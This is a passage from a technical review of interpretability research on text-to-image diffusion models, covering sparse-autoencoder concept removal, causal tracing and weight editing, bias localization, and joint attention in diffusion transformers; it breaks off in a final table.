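Labeled features let researchers remove a concept without retraining the generator. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw 20 objects in 50 styles. They trained one dictionary for objects and one for styles, on two neighboring blocks of the up path, using activations from all 50 steps and 81,600 prompts.

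The method chooses which features to block by comparing each feature's share of the total activation on images with the concept and on images without it, separately at every step. On average, only 1.9 features per object passed the threshold. During generation, the method multiplies a chosen feature's coefficient by a negative number at positions where the feature exceeds its usual level. It leaves the other features alone and adds back whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

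The table compares the method with ESD and SalUn, two methods that retrain the generator. Image classifiers tested whether the concept was gone and whether the rest of the prompt was still recognizable. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
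| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

SAeUron had the best overall result on styles, but SalUn was clearly better on objects. Blocking an object's features often damaged the style as well, so these features are less specific than their small number suggests. SAeUron's removal rate fell only slightly under an attack that searched for five extra tokens to bring the concept back, while the other methods' rates fell sharply. SAeUron slows generation by about 10%.

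As with attention heads, a negative multiplier reverses a feature's contribution rather than just removing it. The results therefore show that the features are useful for controlling a concept, but not that the network needs them to draw it. Information about the object also remains outside these features, since Cywiński and Deja could identify objects well above chance from randomly chosen features, even in the unprompted run. The dictionaries' training data also included every style and object, and removal worked less well for concepts absent from that data.

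Later methods use concept labels during training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a loss that separates the feature patterns of different concepts.

### Autoencoders on the bottleneck

In 2024, Ijishakin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the U-Net's bottleneck. According to *CASL*, changing single features changed the generated image, but people still had to work out afterward what each feature meant. *CASL* addresses this in face models with a dictionary of 65,536 features and a second training stage. For each attribute, this stage learns a linear map from the features to a change in the bottleneck, using a CLIP loss like that of Kwon and colleagues. *CASL* treats the features with the largest weights in the map as aligned with the attribute.

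*CASL* measures an edit's precision by dividing the change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others. Editing through a single feature scored 4.5 for smiling and 1.8 for youth, while Asyrp scored 3.2 and 1.7. Each score comes from only 32 images and has a large spread, so the difference for youth is little evidence that single-feature editing is more precise.

Even after this alignment, concepts were spread across several features. A classifier recognized smiling with 67% accuracy from the top feature alone and 99% from 16 features. For big noses, accuracy rose only from 68% to 82%. But editing several features at once made the edits less precise. The vector that *CASL* adds comes from the supervised map, not from the autoencoder's decoder. A clean smile edit therefore shows that the feature is useful for controlling a learned edit, but not that the feature's own dictionary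 vector represents smiling.

### One dictionary for many steps

All these methods have difficulty relating activations across denoising steps. Features from dictionaries trained separately for each step are not directly comparable, so Tinaz and colleagues had to match features across steps by comparing the words in their labels. SAeUron uses a single dictionary for all steps, which keeps the features the same throughout, but each step's activation is still handled as an unrelated example.

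In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) wanted features that describe the whole generation process and also record when something new enters it. They took the activation at one bottleneck position of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation, giving a trajectory of six vectors. An autoencoder can reconstruct all six at once, so that each feature is also a trajectory. But activations change slowly, and a linear prediction from the previous point explained 67% of the variance at the later points. An ordinary autoencoder would therefore use most of its features for content carried forward from earlier points.

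Their solution is to subtract the prediction first. If $a_i$ is the activation at point $i$, after normalization, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the fitted predictor, the residual is

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The autoencoder is trained to rebuild $(a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5)$ instead of $(a_0, a_1, \dots, a_5)$. No information is lost, because anyone with the predictors can compute either list from the other. The only difference is in how the loss counts errors. If $e$ is the error in the rebuilt trajectory of activations, the residual version minimizes

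$$e^{\top} M e, \qquad M = L^{\top}\Sigma^{-2}L$$

where $L$ is the linear map that subtracts the predictions and $\Sigma$ rescales each entry. The ordinary version has the same form without $L$.

A simple example of the effect has one number per point and a predictor that repeats the previous value. Content that appears at the third point and stays gives the trajectory (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose residuals are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). An autoencoder that misses this content has a squared error of 4 on the activations and 1 on the residuals. For content that appears only at the last point, the error is 1 in both cases. An autoencoder trained on activations therefore reduces its error more by representing early content that persists, and it neglects late changes. With residuals, missing a change adds the same error whenever the change occurs, and a feature can describe the change with a single nonzero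 entry.

Yeung and colleagues therefore argue that the reconstruction loss determines what a dictionary represents. Training a dictionary to rebuild activations yields features for what is present at each point, while training it to rebuild residuals yields features for what is new. Neither loss is the correct one, so a lower reconstruction error does not automatically make a dictionary better for interpretation.

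The experiments support this. In the residual version, 64% of features had at least three-fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% in the ordinary version. Part of this gap comes from measuring the effects with the same linear predictors. Measuring them as plain differences between points gave 59% and 37%.

Yeung and colleagues took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench and switched from one prompt to the other at one of four steps. They then tested whether a classifier could identify this known step from the resulting change in the features.

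| Dictionary | Follows a feature across steps | Correct step, all features (chance 25%) | Correct step, five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each point, on residuals | no | 63% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One shared by all points | yes | 35% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Whole trajectories of activations | yes | 31% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
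| Whole trajectories of residuals | yes | 45% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Separate dictionaries did best when all features were used, because each feature belongs to one point and so reveals the timing. Among the designs that can follow a feature across points, the residual version did best, and it steered images about as well as the others. The shared dictionary explained much of the variance in the activations but little of the variance in the residuals. This affects how to interpret the transfer from SDXL Turbo to SDXL. Because content persists between steps, a dictionary can explain most of the variance at every step and still miss much of what each step adds.

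Yeung and colleagues studied only one layer of the U-Net. Their predictors are linear, so the residuals still contain any carried-over content that only a nonlinear predictor would capture. Their features also show when a change happened better than they show what changed. A classifier using the five most informative features could barely distinguish between switches that altered an object, a color or a style.

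## Locating concepts and styles in layers and neurons

A sparse dictionary describes one layer, so somebody has to choose the layer first. Many researchers have looked for the layer, block or weight responsible for a concept, and they often report that the concept is "stored" or "localized" there. This can mean three different things:

- The layer is necessary. If it stops receiving information about Van Gogh, the style disappears.
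- The layer is sufficient. If only this layer has the right information about Van Gogh, the style still appears.
- The layer is editable. Changing its weights or activations changes the style.

A layer can be sufficient to produce a style, necessary for it, or a place where an edit can change it, and none of these properties implies the others. If two layers can each supply the style on their own, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. An edit can also overwrite a style at a layer that had no part in producing it.

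### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models. They generated each image in three ways:

1. The clean run uses an intact prompt, such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
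3. The restored run keeps the corrupted prompt but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns in the third run, the layer counts as causal. This tests sufficiency, because the rest of the network still receives the corrupted prompt.

The captions covered four attributes: objects, style, color and action. For objects, 168 captions placed 24 everyday things in seven locations. Style and color had 560 captions each, pairing 80 objects with seven styles or seven colors. The action captions described animals eating, running or sitting. The team did not focus on viewpoint and number, which Stable Diffusion often gets wrong even with an intact prompt. They measured success by CLIP similarity between the restored image and the caption, with a cutoff based on human judgments of images from ten prompts per attribute.

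Layers throughout the U-Net could restore an attribute, with the highest concentration in the up path, and the set of layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colors or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the bottleneck restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing, although text enters this U-Net only through cross-attention.

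The result for style shows why a layer can have a causal effect without storing knowledge. The first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention layer, so it has no information from the prompt at the first step. At later steps it can carry information about Van Gogh only because the partly denoised latent already contains some. Copying its activations therefore restores part of the clean picture, whichever layers first produced the style. Basu and colleagues also found that copying activations from some layers nearly restored the image after noise had been added to the entire text embedding.

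The pattern was very different in the CLIP text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feedforward layer. For all four attributes, the only state that restored the image was the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". Each token in CLIP can use information only from itself and the tokens before it, so "Gogh" is the earliest token that can combine the two words. Restoring a later layer probably fails because other tokens have already taken in the corrupted version.

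### A closed-form edit

A single decisive state is a convenient target for an edit. Basu and colleagues changed only the matrix $W$ that produces the first self-attention layer's output. To remove Van Gogh's style, they took the input $k$ that this matrix receives at the last subject token of "Van Gogh", and the output $v$ that it normally gives for "painting". They then looked for a matrix that turns $k$ into $v$ while staying close to the original $W'$:

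$$\min_W \sum_i \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W-W'\|^2$$

The sum covers several such pairs of captions. No training is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

With a single pair, the new output for $k$ is a weighted average of the old output and the desired one:

$$Wk = \frac{\lambda\, W'k + \|k\|^2\, v}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}$$

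If $\|k\|^2 = 9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the result is 90% of the way to "painting". The edit doesn't change the output for inputs perpendicular to $k$, so it affects another artist only to the extent that the artist's vector overlaps with Van Gogh's.

The edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the methods that retrain the U-Net, and it lowered CLIP similarity to the removed concepts about as much as those methods did. It could remove 50 artists' styles from one model and could also update facts. For prompts about the president of the United States, similarity to Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and similarity to Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit had no useful effect at the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder.

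The edit changes what the words "Van Gogh" lead to, but it leaves the denoising network unchanged, including the weights that turn text embeddings into swirling brushstrokes. The update about the president works the same way and relies on the U-Net already being able to draw Biden.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. In SDXL, only about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layers. The single decisive state in the text encoder was present in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd, so the earlier edit had no obvious target in those two.

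Their alternative tests whether particular layers need the concept in the prompt. Most cross-attention layers receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while a small window of adjacent layers receives "a painting". If the style disappears, the layers in the window were necessary for it. The method slides the window through the network, picks the position where the image's CLIP similarity to the original prompt falls most, and looks for the smallest window that still removes the style.

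For facts, the test is closer to a test of sufficiency. For example, a small window of layers receives "Joe Biden" while the rest receive a prompt for the president. The best window is the one that makes the picture look most like Biden, and the table lists its first layer.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
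| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 to 5 |

Five people compared images with and without the replacement and confirmed the intended change 93% of the time. If the layers are numbered in the order SDXL runs them, layer 45 is in up.0.1, the block where Surkov and colleagues found sparse features for style.

In DeepFloyd, the best window of layers depended on the prompt rather than the type of concept. It started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the American president, although both are facts about who holds an office.

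These results need not conflict with the earlier tracing, in which cross-attention hardly mattered, because the two methods test different things. A cross-attention layer can be necessary for a style without being able to restore it alone. The replacement method also searches only cross-attention layers, so it cannot detect the role of other layers.

The 2024 team then applied a closed-form edit like the earlier one to the key and value matrices of the layers they had found. The edit removed styles more effectively in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, a fine-tuned relative, than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Updating facts worked about equally well in all four models.

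The edit failed in DeepFloyd, even at layers where replacing the prompt had worked. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder. Their edit changes a layer's response to only the subject's last token, but in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder every token can attend to all the others, so tokens after the subject also carry information about it. A particular edit can therefore fail at a layer even when that layer is necessary for the concept.

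They also looked for individual neurons that affect style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the key and value neurons in the layers that control style by how much their activations differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style. Switching off 100 weakened it further but also lowered image quality, probably because these neurons contribute to other attributes too.

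### Ranking the blocks of diffusion transformers

A search over windows requires generating a new set of images for every position. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank all the blocks from ordinary generation runs instead. For each block, they measure how much the text token $j$ adds to the image token $i$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o\Big\|$$

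Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. This measure includes the values, which an attention map leaves out. With a single head, a token with weight 0.1 and a projected value of length 3 contributes 0.3, more than the 0.1 from a token with weight 0.5 and a projected value of length 0.2. A block's score is this measure for the tokens that name the concept, averaged over image positions, prompts and starting noises.

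To test the ranking, the team gave the top $K$ blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". In FLUX the text vectors change from block to block, so they ran both prompts and copied the neutral run's text vectors into those blocks. The concepts included 1,108 artists along with celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content.

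Concepts were concentrated in a few of SANA's 10 blocks but spread more widely across PixArt-α's 28. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in just two of its 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Animals were harder to remove than characters, places or celebrities.

For PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues used a style similarity measure to count how many artists' styles were still recognizable as they increased $K$, the number of blocks from which they removed the artist's name. With four blocks changed, about 80% of the styles were gone. Removing Picasso's style usually required changing six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's required about 12. These results measure necessity, meaning how many blocks must lose the artist's name before the style disappears. They don't show that four blocks hold most styles. Van Gogh's style survives when eight blocks lose his name, so the remaining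 20 must be sufficient to produce a recognizable version of it.

The team suggests that abstract, simple styles depend on fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. They grouped artists by the number of blocks required and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched known features of the artists' styles. GPT-4o identified this pattern, and example pictures seem to fit it. This is weak evidence, because a language model can find a plausible theme in almost any list of artists. Fame could also explain some of the differences. Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso are much better known than Patrick Caulfield, whose style disappeared after very few replacements, and an image generator trained on many of an artist's pictures may need less prompting to imitate them.

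The ranking is fast but doesn't always find the most important blocks. With six blocks, the best window from an exhaustive search lowered the average style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, but the ranked blocks lowered it only to 0.778. The search took about 28 times as long as the ranking.

Zarei and colleagues also used the ranking to decide which blocks to retrain. Retraining five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed styles about as well as retraining the whole model, with less damage to other concepts and about 30% less memory. They compared this only with retraining all 28 blocks, so the result doesn't show that the chosen five work better than another five would.

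### Attributing a concept to single weights

A layer contains millions of weights, which may have different roles. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate what would happen if each weight were zero. Let $J$ measure how strongly the model expresses a concept. For removing concepts, they use the squared difference between the noise predictions with the concept's prompt and with an empty one. To a first approximation, setting the weight $w_i$ to zero lowers $J$ by

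$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give this score for every weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, which means it supports the concept, while a negative score means the weight suppresses it. The approximation works best for small changes. In a thousand trials that each removed a small random set of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones.

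They then removed the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights in the U-Net's feedforward layers for each of ten objects, such as a church or a parachute. On average, an image classifier recognized the removed object in 1.8% of images, down from 78%. For the other nine objects, recognition fell from 78% to 71%. Doing the same in the cross-attention layers was much less precise, leaving the removed object recognizable in 25% of images and reducing recognition of the others to 42%.

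Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localized in a small number of weights, whereas Basu and colleagues had found it distributed. They disagree mostly because they use different units to judge localization. Nguyen and colleagues' removal method selects up to 0.1% of the weights in every row of every layer it edits, so the selected weights are few but spread across the network.

Removing weights with negative scores had the opposite effect. Recognition of cassette players, which the model usually draws badly, rose from 7% to 28%, and recognition of chain saws rose from 69% to 98%.

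In the most revealing experiment, reported in the appendix, they doubled the weights that suppress an object instead of removing the ones that support it. Recognition of the object fell to 3.5%, compared with 1.6% for removal in the same experiment, and recognition of other objects stayed at about 71% in both cases. Changing either of two separate sets of weights can therefore erase an object almost equally well, although the method's scores identify only one set as supporting it.

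*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses gradients to score whole components rather than weights. It gradually changes the inputs of one generation into those of another and estimates each component's effect on a text-based reading of the activations. It covers five attributes, including rendering style and main subject. The scores measure effects on this reading, so the components' effects on the generated pictures still need to be tested.

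### Where a social bias arises

Generators often draw people in an occupation as mostly one gender or race, even when the prompt specifies neither. To look for the cause, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the U-Net's bottleneck and trained a small classifier to predict gender, age or race from the autoencoder's features. They used the classifier's gradients to find the most influential features, then scaled or shifted these during generation.

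Bias was measured as the distance between the actual proportions of groups and an even split, so zero means perfect balance. In a model trained on celebrity faces, the distance for gender fell from 0.226 to 0.002, but the distance for race fell only from 0.718 to 0.447. An older method that shifts the whole bottleneck did equally well on gender and better on race, at 0.317. In Stable Diffusion, across four occupations, the distance for gender fell from 0.564 to 0.046.

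The features suggest what the model associates with gender. Some changed short hair or mustaches, and one for side poses affected both age and gender. But Shi and colleagues chose the bottleneck in advance to match earlier methods, so their results show that bias can be edited there without showing that it arises there.

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared layers in FLUX.1 "dev" and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran two prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, starting from the same noise. During the early steps, they copied the image tokens' output at one layer from the second run into the first. They scored the layer as one minus the LPIPS distance between the resulting picture and the second run's. In FLUX the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, and in Stable Diffusion 3 the team selected six layers.

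These scores have two weaknesses as a measure of bias. LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer can score well by transferring a pose or background. Both prompts also name the attribute, so the test finds layers through which an explicit word like "female" takes effect, but the model's preference when the prompt names no gender could arise elsewhere.

Next, the team learned a steering vector for each selected layer and added it during the early steps. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3 on a scale where 1 means equal proportions and 0 means only one group appears.

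| Layers steered | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Layers found by tracing | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that control over stereotypes is concentrated in the layers they found. Those layers did work best, but randomly chosen layers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, so the edit is much weaker evidence for the location than it would have seemed without the random control.

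### From "editing works here" to "it is stored here"

Many claims about location rest on an inference like this:

1. Editing layer L changes how the model draws a concept and leaves other images mostly intact.
2. The edit would not work at a layer that doesn't store the concept.
3. Therefore, layer L stores the concept.

The first premise is roughly true of the successful edits described here, but a model that no longer draws a concept from ordinary prompts may still be able to draw it. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the weights for nudity, two attacks that searched for a suitable prompt brought it back in 68% and 69% of attempts, so the remaining weights were evidently enough to draw it.

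The second premise has less support, and the best evidence comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could reproduce. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much information about it each layer carried, then edited the fact at different layers. If edits work best in the layers where a fact is stored, they should work best where the tracing effect is strongest.

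The tracing effect had almost no relationship to editing success. It explained 1.6% of the variation in success, while the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative. Tracing was hardly more informative when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation in which every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their account, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. The same explanation could apply to diffusion transformers, which also have a residual stream.

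*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that even a control that edits random places, which should expose such cases, can mislead. The paper starts from an earlier method that makes a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the ones where classifiers could best tell true answers from false ones. With the original edit, these heads did far better than random ones.

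Then they optimized the edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and both worked nearly as well as retraining the model's attention output weights for truthfulness. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The original contrast between chosen and random heads had come from a weak edit, which used the same activations used to choose the heads.

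This weakens the second premise's best evidence from image models, the failure of the text-encoder edit at the other 11 layers. Basu and colleagues used the same simple formula at every layer, and an edit optimized for a later layer might have succeeded. The form of the edit matters a lot, since the formula failed in DeepFloyd even at layers that were necessary for the concept.

The language-model results cover short factual statements and truthful answers, and image generation may differ. In Stable Diffusion 3, edits worked better at the traced layers, which suggests that tracing can sometimes help to choose where to edit. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal in GPT-J, but tracing did not predict which layer would work best. Someone who only wants a working edit can try it at each layer and measure the result, without first finding where the concept is stored.

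## Joint attention between text and image in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which text tokens receive information from the image as well as passing information to it. By the middle of the network, the vector at the token "dog" may contain information about the dog being generated in the image.

### Four parts of one matrix

The medium version of Stable Diffusion 3 uses 4,096 image tokens for a standard picture and 333 text tokens, of which 77 come from CLIP and 256 from T5. Each attention head computes a matrix with 4,429 rows and 4,429 columns. A row holds the weights that one token gives to all tokens, and it adds up to one. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, divide the matrix into four parts:

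| Part | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Image reading image | 4,096 × 4,096 | carries layout and shape, like self-attention in a U-Net |
| Image reading text | 4,096 × 333 | brings the prompt into the picture, like cross-attention |
| Text reading image | 333 × 4,096 | writes information about the picture into the text vectors |
| Text reading text | 333 × 333 | mostly links each token to itself |

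The third part has no counterpart in a U-Net. Naming is inconsistent across papers. Shin and colleagues use "T2I" for image tokens attending to text tokens, while other papers call this "I2T".

Either of the two attention blocks that connect text and image can supply an attention map for "dog", but the block with image queries and text keys gives the better one. In the other block, "dog" has a single row of weights spread over thousands of image positions, so a large dog gets only a little weight at each. With image queries, each position has its own row, so all the positions on the dog can give the word a high weight.

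### Competition for attention

If $s_{ij}$ is the score between image position $i$ and text token $j$, the weight is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in\text{text}}e^{s_{ik}}+\sum_{k\in\text{image}}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Joint attention normalizes its weights over text and image tokens together, whereas cross-attention normalizes them over text tokens alone. With 512 text tokens and 4,096 image tokens, as in FLUX, equal scores would give the text one-ninth of the weight in joint attention and all of it in cross-attention. If one word had a score of 2 and every other token had a score of 0, the word's weight would be 0.16% in joint attention and 1.4% in cross-attention.

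Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that this competition causes missing objects and wrong layouts. To fix this, they multiply the image-to-text attention scores by a factor above 1 during the early steps. A factor of 1.5 would raise the word's weight in the example to 0.43%. On a standard benchmark, scores for spatial relations rose by a relative 16.4% in FLUX.1 "dev" and 28.3% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These gains also include the effect of fine-tuning the attention layers, which the team added to suppress artifacts.

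The share of attention that text gets depends on its attention scores as well as its number of tokens, and training can raise those scores. In FLUX, text would get half of the weight if its scores were higher than the image's by about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8, the ratio of image to text tokens). *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that image positions in Stable Diffusion 3 gave text a disproportionately large share of their attention, although some of it may go to special tokens that collect attention whatever the prompt. Text can get more weight than its number of tokens would suggest and still get less than in cross-attention.

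### Concept tokens that only read

A map taken from joint attention covers only the words in the prompt, and adding a word to get its map would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding separate concept tokens for words such as "dragon" or "sky". These tokens pass through the same weights as the prompt's tokens, and they attend to the image and to one another. The image and prompt tokens do not attend to them, so the picture does not change.

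Helbling and colleagues then compare the attention layer's output vectors instead of using its attention weights. To map a concept, they take the dot product of its output vector with the output vector at each image position. They convert these products into shares with a softmax over the concepts, then average the maps over several blocks.

They tested the maps on photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They added noise to each photograph, ran FLUX.1 "schnell" on it, and compared the resulting regions with the outlines. The table gives the mean IoU, out of 100.

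| Method | ImageNet photographs | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| FLUX attention weights | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |

A plausible reason for the sharper maps is that an attention weight depends on a single match between a query and a key, whereas an output vector combines information from all the positions a token attends to. The "dog" token and the image positions on the dog both attend mostly to those positions, so their outputs become similar. Two other results fit this explanation. Comparing the value vectors before attention mixed them scored only 29.7 on the ImageNet photographs, and preventing the concept tokens from attending to the image lowered the score from 71.0 to 34.9.

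The comparison with attention weights is less favorable to FLUX than it could be, because Helbling and colleagues took those weights from the attention of text tokens to image tokens, the part of joint attention that gives the weaker maps.

### The blocks that connect words to regions

*Seg4Diff* looked for the blocks in which attention from image tokens to text tokens works best. It used Stable Diffusion 3 without the T5 encoder to save memory, which left 77 text tokens. In most blocks, the image features were organized largely by position, but in the ninth they grouped by object. The text tokens' value vectors were also unusually long in that block compared with the image tokens', so the same attention weight brought in more from the text.

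The ninth block also gave the best segmentation. For each photograph, the prompt listed the classes present, such as "car mountain sky water", which made the task easier than having to recognize them. The method then assigned every position to the word with the highest weight. The mean IoU was 89.2 on Pascal VOC and 34.2 on ADE20K, a collection of more complex scenes. The same method scored lower with FLUX, a larger model, at 83.1 and 23.9. Shin and colleagues likewise found that attention maps get noisier as these models grow.

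To test whether the ninth block matters for generation, *Seg4Diff* blurred the attention weights from image positions to text tokens, one block at a time. The blur replaced the weight on each text token with a nearly even average over five neighboring tokens. Each image position still gave the same total weight to text but could no longer select a particular word. Blurring the ninth block produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other blocks mostly caused minor damage. Following the prompt therefore requires selecting words in this block. But the same blur also disturbs the image more in this block than it would elsewhere, because the text's value vectors are so long there.

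In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) searched for important blocks in FLUX without examining attention. They skipped one block at a time, passing the residual stream through unchanged, and generated pictures for 64 prompts. They called a block vital if skipping it made the pictures much less similar to the originals, as measured with the image-recognition network DINOv2. Skipping block 0 left only noise, skipping block 18 changed the structure and the subject's identity, and skipping block 56 changed texture and fine detail.

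| Study | What it measured | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 "dev" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seg4Diff* | segmentation of photographs and length of text values | 9 | 12, 17 |
| Shin and colleagues, best five | match with automatic outlines in generated pictures | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 | 18, 17, 12, 14, 11 |
| Avrahami and colleagues | change in the picture when skipped | 0, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54, 56 |

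Avrahami and colleagues count blocks from zero. If *Seg4Diff* counts from one, its ninth block is their block 8, which is also on the other two lists. The agreement on the middle blocks is good evidence because the three studies used different measurements. Eight of the ten vital blocks in FLUX stayed on the list under all four similarity measures that Avrahami and colleagues tried, so the choice of measure matters little there.

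The vital blocks at the start and end of FLUX are not among those with the best maps, so a block can be essential without aligning words with regions. In their search for social bias in FLUX, Chen and colleagues found four layers that stood out. Three of these (2, 18 and 54) are also vital blocks, so the search may partly have found layers that strongly affect any picture.

To separate a block's general importance from its use of text, *TexTailor* (2026) either removed the block or disabled only its text input in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 "dev" and Qwen-Image. Disabling the text did more damage than removing the block, especially in blocks 0 to 20. This may be because a removed block adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas a block without text still adds an update, possibly a wrong one. Block 18 in FLUX again stood out when removed, perhaps because it is the last block with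 separate weights for text and image.

### Rare meanings in the text stream

Since the text vectors keep changing inside the network, a meaning could be present when they enter and still fail to affect the picture. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe that a model can draw "a child riding a swing" but struggles with "a carrot riding a swing". The model evidently has some representation of riding a swing, so they tried to make the prompt's tokens easier to tell apart.

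One intervention moves the text vectors further from their average before every joint-attention block. If two tokens have the values 4 and 6 in some dimension, doubling their distance from the average of 5 gives 3 and 7. With this change, the model generated combinations it had previously missed, such as a golden retriever with tiger stripes. The intervention needs no training and adds no information about tigers, so the network must already have been able to draw the stripes.

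A larger spread can also amplify directions unrelated to the prompt. To check, Kang and colleagues subtracted the text vectors for an empty prompt from those for the actual prompt and measured how well the modified vectors lined up with the difference. Alignment improved for about 75% of 500 starting noises. Where alignment got worse, the rare element was often still missing. Their full method, ToRA, therefore increases the spread only along the main directions of variation and rotates the remaining ones toward the prompt's meaning.

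These results show that changes to the text stream can determine what appears in the picture. They are weaker evidence that rare meanings in particular are present but unused in that stream, because ToRA also improved pictures for common prompts. ToRA may strengthen the text's influence in general.

### Signs of a missing object

Text tokens also carry information about what the picture lacks. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with FLUX.1 "dev" from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". They recorded the key vectors of the object words in every attention head and labeled each object as present or missing in the finished picture. They then trained a linear classifier for each head to predict the label from the key vector.

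The best head reached 91.0% accuracy, and the top 300 of the 1,368 heads all exceeded 80%. Heads in early layers were near chance. If the classifiers had only learned which objects FLUX tends to omit, the early layers should have been enough, so the information must come largely from the image, through text tokens attending to image tokens. In one example, the predicted probability that an object was present began to rise at the step where the object became visible in the model's prediction of the clean image (the fourth step for the book and the fifth for the car).

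Baek and colleagues then shifted the keys of the object words along the direction from "present" to "missing" during the first 15 of 30 steps. They expected that a stronger signal that an object was missing would make the network draw it. The table shows accuracy by the number of objects in the prompt.

| Change to the keys | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
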